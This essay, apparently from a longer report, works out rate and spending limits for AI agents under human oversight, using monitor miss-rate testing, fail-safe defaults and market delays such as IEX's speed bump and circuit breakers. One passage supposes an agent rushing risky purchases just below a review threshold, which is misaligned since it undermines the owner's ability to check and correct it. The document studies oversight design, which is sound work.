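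The company needs to test the monitor separately on many planted faults of different kinds, because the overseer's own test doesn't include enough of them to measure the monitor's miss rate. If the monitor catches all of 60 realistic faults, the company can be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 5% of faults like them. If it catches 57, the measured miss rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be 10%, which would cut the justified cap from 550 refunds a minute to 303. The company should use the less favourable figure and repeat the test whenever the agent, the monitor or the work changes.

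The agent also needs a safe default for when the monitor fails. If the monitor works by blocking bad refunds, every refund will go through when it crashes. Requiring the monitor to clear each refund prevents this, but a crash then stops all refunds until someone restores the monitor. Where a complete stop would cause harm, the agent could drop automatically to the rate an unaided overseer can handle. The company should test the default by switching the monitor off without warning.

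Finally, overseers need regular practice without the monitor. A monthly session would keep up their skills and let the company measure their current unaided response time. They should also practise with the monitor running but set to miss a planted fault, since the British readers did worse in that situation than when they worked alone. The company should use the slower of the two response times in its calculation.

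If a company can't meet these conditions, it should set the limit by what its overseers can do unaided. Even if it meets all of them, it should use that unaided limit for any loss it could not survive, because a low miss rate makes such a loss less likely but does not reduce its size. The response time it uses should still be the slower one from those tests. For losses the company can absorb, the monitor can justify a higher cap, calculated from the measured miss rate and the time people take to stop what the monitor has missed.

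## Setting limits when one agent serves several purposes

One agent can have rivals, an overseer and observers at the same time, and each may call for a different limit on its speed. Financial markets have faced this problem for decades. They use several delays for different purposes, and the longest are millions of times as long as the shortest.

### Delays in financial markets

IEX, a US stock exchange, delays incoming orders by 350 microseconds (millionths of a second). The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) explains why in an order published in the Federal Register (2020). Suppose an investor's order to buy shares follows the best price on the wider market, and that price falls from $10.00 to $9.98. Some traders pay for faster data and connections, so they learn of the fall before IEX does and could sell to the investor at the old price. The delay applies to their orders but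 not to the market data IEX receives, so IEX's software has time to lower the investor's price first.

This advantage matters most in very short periods. IEX uses a formula to identify moments when a price is about to move. In September 2019 those moments added up to 1.64 seconds per stock per day, but about a third of the orders that could trade immediately arrived during them. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, objected that this didn't prove anyone was exploiting out-of-date prices, because IEX hadn't checked how many of the orders came from ordinary investors or had some other purpose.

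IEX's delay is about 700 times shorter than a typical human reaction time, too short for anyone to act in. It protects investors whose orders the exchange's software manages, so the reference human is one equipped with tools. The law firm Parker Poe (2016) notes that SEC staff treat delays of less than a millisecond as too small to matter when other trading venues must honour an exchange's prices. IEX once applied the same delay to outgoing messages, but the SEC later approved a reduction (SEC, *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change To Amend IEX Rule 11.510*).

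US market-wide trading halts last 15 minutes, about 2.6 million times as long as IEX's delay. One begins when the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, falls 7% below the previous day's close, and another begins if the fall reaches 13%. Neither applies after 3:25 p.m., but a 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day. According to the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), the halts give markets and their participants a chance to assess conditions. Traders use software, but 15 minutes also gives them time to read the news, talk to colleagues and decide what to do.

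A third approach makes small differences in speed almost worthless. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015) proposed that exchanges hold frequent batch auctions, for example every tenth of a second, instead of processing orders one at a time. The exchange would collect the orders that arrived in each interval and match them at a single price.

Suppose news makes a share worth $10.05 while someone is still offering to sell it for $10.00. On an ordinary exchange, the first trader to respond makes five cents. In a batch auction, everyone who responds within the same tenth of a second competes on price, so most of the five cents goes to the seller. A trader who is 100 microseconds faster than the others has an advantage only if the news arrives in the last 100 microseconds of the interval, which would happen about one time in 1,000.

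South Korea uses a much longer batch auction to calm individual stocks. When a stock's price swings sharply, the exchange collects orders for two minutes and then matches them at one price (Korea JoongAng Daily, *KRX after-hours market triggers volatility brakes 1,600 times on debut*). South Korea also has a "sidecar", which pauses only program trading, where software sends orders for many shares together. Individual investors can keep placing ordinary orders during the five-minute pause (Lee, 2026, *Korea's sidecar system faces test as triggers hit record high*).

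| Measure | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| IEX's delay | 350 microseconds | Let the exchange update prices before faster traders can exploit them |
| Frequent batch auction (proposed) | A tenth of a second | Make traders compete on price instead of speed |
| Korean single-stock auction | Two minutes | Curb abnormal swings in one stock |
| Korean sidecar | Five minutes | Keep software from spreading swings in futures to share prices |
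| US market-wide halt | 15 minutes | Give people time to judge the state of the market |

### Whether trading halts work

The US trading halt took effect on four days in March 2020, as COVID-19 spread. In a filing published as the SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rule Change* (2021), the New York Stock Exchange agreed with an industry group that the halts appeared to have calmed the market. The SEC accepted that the halts had worked mechanically and done no apparent harm, but found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive. Three of the halts began within six minutes of the market's opening, one after a single second, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare with later trading. Prices also tend to settle during the morning, with or without a halt.

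*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that stocks became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that people also bought more of the stocks that had fallen hardest. This is consistent with some buyers having used the pause to look for bargains, but doesn't prove it.

A halt may also do harm before it starts. Traders who expect one soon may rush to sell, which pushes the price towards the trigger. Economists call this the magnet effect. Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023) quotes the summary of an economic model that predicts it, and the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observed that prices seemed to fall faster as they approached the threshold in March 2020. But prices can also fall faster because a panic is getting worse. *Circuit breakers and market quality*, which used detailed trading data, found that traders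 tended to hold back just before the halts. This is the more direct evidence for the US halts, and it counts against a magnet effect.

An agent's developer should check whether the agent behaves differently as it nears a limit. If an agent knows that it must stop for review after spending $1,000, and its training rewarded it for finishing tasks, it might rush through its riskier purchases when it has spent $950. The developer can compare the agent's behaviour just below the threshold with its behaviour earlier on.

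Korea's experience in 2026 was less encouraging. On 28 and 29 July, the exchange stopped program trading after an early fall, but share prices kept falling until they triggered a halt of the whole market. By then, nine of the 15 market-wide halts triggered by KOSPI, the main Korean share index, since 1998 had come in 2026, according to Herald Business' *Circuit breakers triggered for second straight day*. Lee quotes an economist who thought some fall was inevitable because the market had overheated. If that is right, a continued fall doesn't show that a halt failed, since people may have used the time to judge the market correctly and still decided to sell.

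### A purchasing agent with rivals and an owner

Suppose a small engineering company uses an agent to buy second-hand machines in timed online auctions. A lathe is on sale until 3 p.m., when the highest bidder wins and pays what they bid. The site allows bidding software, and the company's rivals use programs that bid in the last second, too late for a person to respond.

The three purposes lead to different limits. It is fair for the agent to bid in the last second, because its rivals are allowed to use tools that do. Oversight requires giving the owner 90 seconds to notice a bad bid and object. Legibility requires a record the owner can understand.

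If the agent had to show the owner every bid 90 seconds before making it, it would have to choose its last bid by 2:58:30. Suppose it chooses $3,000 and a rival bids $3,100 in the last second. The agent can't respond in time, and the company loses a lathe it would have paid $4,000 for. The agent could bid $4,000 at the start, but then the company might pay $900 more than the rival's best offer.

The owner can avoid this by approving a maximum price beforehand. In the morning, they look at the listing and decide the lathe is worth up to $4,000. When the rival bids $3,100 at the last moment, the agent bids $3,150 and wins. This gives the owner hours to judge what the lathe is worth, while still letting the agent respond quickly.

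| Purpose | Limit if this were the only purpose | Limit once the owner has approved a maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness to rival bidders | The agent may bid in the last second | The same |
| Oversight by the owner | The agent waits 90 seconds before every bid | No wait, but no more than $4,000, and only for this lathe |
| Legibility for the owner | The agent keeps a readable record | A short note before approval and a list of bids afterwards |

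The note might describe the lathe, suggest a maximum bid and give the prices of three similar machines. The owner could read a 120-word note in about 30 seconds, at 238 words a minute. Afterwards, the list would show what prompted each bid, such as a rival's offer of $3,100. The owner doesn't have to follow the last second as it happens, so legibility doesn't require the agent to slow down.

Even with a maximum price, the agent could pay $3,900 for a lathe that needs the wrong voltage. The owner should therefore approve a particular listing as well as a price, and the agent should drop out if the seller changes the description. The auction site or the company's bank should also refuse any bid above the maximum, in case the agent misreads its instructions.

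The agent could also win too many auctions. If it has permission to spend $4,000 on each of ten lathes, it could spend $40,000 in an afternoon. The company therefore needs a limit on the total. If mᵢ is the maximum for each open bid and B is the budget that remains, the rule is

m₁ + m₂ + … + mₙ ≤ B.

With $8,000 left, the agent could have two such bids open at a time. Several copies of the agent would have to share the same budget.

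If experienced dealers start bidding $5,000 in the last minute, the lathe may be worth more than the owner thought, but the agent has to let it go. For most purchases, it's reasonable to lose an occasional bargain in order to know the most the company can spend.

Financial markets use similar limits. An investor can set a limit price on an order that IEX's software adjusts, so the software can act quickly without paying more than the investor allows. *Stock market circuit breakers* describes a US rule that prevents trades in an individual stock outside a band around its average price over the previous five minutes. Programs may trade at any speed inside the band. According to Lee, Hong Kong's exchange responds to a sharp move in a major stock by confining its price to a band for five minutes instead of halting trading.

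### A procedure for combining limits

The same approach works for other agents with more than one purpose.

1. Write down each purpose and the person whose abilities matter to it.
2. For each purpose, set a limit on every quantity that affects it, such as speed, spending or the number of copies. Leave out any limit that the purpose doesn't need.
3. Where several purposes limit the same quantity at the same time, use the tightest limit. That means the lowest cap or the longest delay.
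4. If the result is a severe limit on speed, look for a limit on stakes, permissions or reversibility that would make it unnecessary. Then go back to the second step and recalculate.

For example, if the fairness limit is 264 actions a minute, the oversight limit is 33 and legibility requires no speed limit, the agent may take at most 33. This is still fair to its rivals, but it puts the agent at a disadvantage. If the agent loses, the organiser learns little from the result about how well it could have played at 264.

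The phrase "at the same time" in the third step can let an agent keep much of its speed. In a StarCraft exhibition, the players need a fair match and the audience needs to understand it. The organiser doesn't have to slow the agent for the audience, because commentators can replay an important battle at quarter speed afterwards. But a supervisor who may have to stop the agent mid-battle needs to follow the battle as it happens.

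In the fourth step, the lathe's maximum price is a limit on stakes. Giving an agent an account that can read a database but can't delete it would limit its permissions. The company could make a purchase reversible by restricting the agent to sellers who accept returns for 14 days, giving the owner two weeks to object instead of 90 seconds.

Sometimes none of these limits is available. If an agent is negotiating to buy a whole company, a single binding offer could ruin the agent's owner, and a sensible maximum price may depend on what the seller reveals during the talks. The owner then has to approve every offer, however much that slows the negotiation.

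### When the purpose leaves a range of numbers

Critics could object that a purpose narrows the choice of limit without fixing it, and the history of US trading halts supports them. The purpose stayed much the same while the length of the first halt went from an hour in 1988 to half an hour in 1996, back to an hour for most of the trading day in 1998, and to 15 minutes in 2012, where it has stayed. Korea's market-wide halt lasts 20 minutes, followed by a ten-minute auction. The New York Stock Exchange admits in its filing that the size of the fall that triggers a halt cannot be set with "surgical precision".

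Narrowing the choice is still very useful. The US figures differ by a factor of four, whereas an exchange that confused the purpose of a halt with that of IEX's delay could be wrong by a factor of millions. The purpose determines which person is relevant and what tools they may use. Setting the number then requires measurements and a judgement about how slow a person to allow for.

A company is also better placed than a regulator to make those measurements. US regulators waited from 2012 to 2020 to see their current trading halt used, and then it was used four times in ten days. A company can test its overseer every week by planting faults.

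### When tools keep improving

Another weakness of a limit based on a tool-equipped human is that it loosens as the tools improve. If the fastest bidding program that rivals are allowed to use halved its delay every year, a one-second limit tied to it would fall to about a millisecond in ten years. By then the limit would hardly restrict the agent, and the auction would mostly reward whoever had the best connection.

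The US halts show how this can happen. When exchanges cut the first halt from an hour to 30 minutes in 1996, they cited technological progress in handling large imbalances between buyers and sellers. That was a good reason if the halt was meant to let the exchanges' systems catch up, but a weaker one if it was meant to give people time to judge, because better systems don't help people think faster.

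In a contest, the organiser can stop this drift by freezing the list of permitted tools on a set date, instead of allowing whatever rivals have. Batch auctions are another solution, because a trader gains very little in them from being faster. For oversight, the company can base its worst-case limit on an unaided person, whose reading speed changes little from year to year.

Fixed limits can become outdated too. Korea's current sidecar rules date from 2001, and Im (2026) reports that market experts want to revise them because fast automated trading has become much more common (*Do South Korea's sidecars still serve purpose?*). KOSPI had triggered 49 sidecars in 2026 by 23 September, compared with 26 in the crisis year of 2008. It triggered another in each of two consecutive trading sessions in November (The Korea Times, 2026, *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp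 fall*).

A limit should therefore come with a date or an event that prompts a review. The SEC included such a requirement in the permanent rules for US trading halts. The exchanges must report on any halt within six months, and must review the rules after a 5% fall in the market, even if no halt occurs. Someone has to decide whether to change the limit and give a reason, so it can't loosen automatically as the tools improve.

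### When rivals don't slow down

A company that adopts a strict oversight limit on its own may lose business to companies that don't. Suppose the engineering company enters 100 auctions a month and gives its owner 90 seconds to consider each bid. If it loses 30 machines to last-second bids, and each would have saved it $300, the delay costs $9,000 a month. Its manager will be tempted to drop the delay, even if every company in the market would prefer a slower, safer auction.

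Traders face similar pressure. The slides *A Market Design Perspective HFT Debate* argue that the race for speed doesn't eliminate the profits from out-of-date prices, so any trader who stops paying for faster equipment leaves those profits to the others.

The company's best first response is to use limits that put its agent at little disadvantage against competitors. For example, an agent with a maximum bid approved by its owner can bid as late as its rivals. Where a delay is the only limit that would work, it should be a rule for everyone. An auction site could extend the closing time by two minutes after every late bid, as some already do. Every owner would then have 90 seconds to consider an answer, and nobody would gain much by bidding in the last second. Batch auctions would similarly make traders in financial markets compete on price rather than speed.

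An operator can sometimes slow down even if its competitors don't. Parker Poe describes IEX as the first US national exchange to delay orders deliberately, and its competitors stayed fast. However, an exchange can offer the delay to its customers as protection, while a company that slows its own purchasing agent bears the disadvantage itself.

Common rules also have to cover everyone who could get around them and take effect everywhere at once. In March 2020, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where futures on US share prices trade, manually halted trading after hearing about each stock-market halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and about 4,400 contracts were traded before trading stopped. Korea's sidecar does not pause futures trading or individual investors' orders, and critics told Lee that traders may rush to place orders before the pause begins. The United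 States had a sidecar from 1988 to 1999 and now relies on market-wide halts and price bands, which apply to both people and programs.

### Limits with no reference human

The most fundamental objection is that some limits can be set without a reference human. The $4,000 maximum for the lathe was based on what the machine was worth to the company, not on anyone's speed or attention. IEX's delay depends on how long the exchange's computers take to update a price. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim recommended batch auctions partly because such auctions take account of "the limits of computers". A critic could conclude that developers should ignore human abilities, decide how much harm they can tolerate, and limit the agent accordingly.

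This is correct for limits that work whether or not anyone is watching. If the refund company's payment system refuses to pay out more than $1,000, the loss can't exceed $1,000, however slowly the overseer responds. The reaction-window formula also uses the overseer's response time as an input. A reference human is necessary when a limit has to give someone a fair chance to compete, enough time to step in or a way to understand what is happening.

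Even a strict cap on losses often depends on human review. The refund agent would reach $1,000 after 50 refunds and have to stop until someone checked them and released more money. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one reviewer can release six batches an hour, which limits the agent to 300 refunds an hour. The company could release the money automatically to avoid the wait, but then $1,000 would no longer be the most it could lose.

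A cap on financial losses doesn't cover harms such as a leak of medical records. A clinic can forbid its agent from sending records outside the building, and this rule needs no reference human. But if the agent's job includes sending records to other hospitals, someone has to check the unusual requests, and the agent must wait as long as that person needs.
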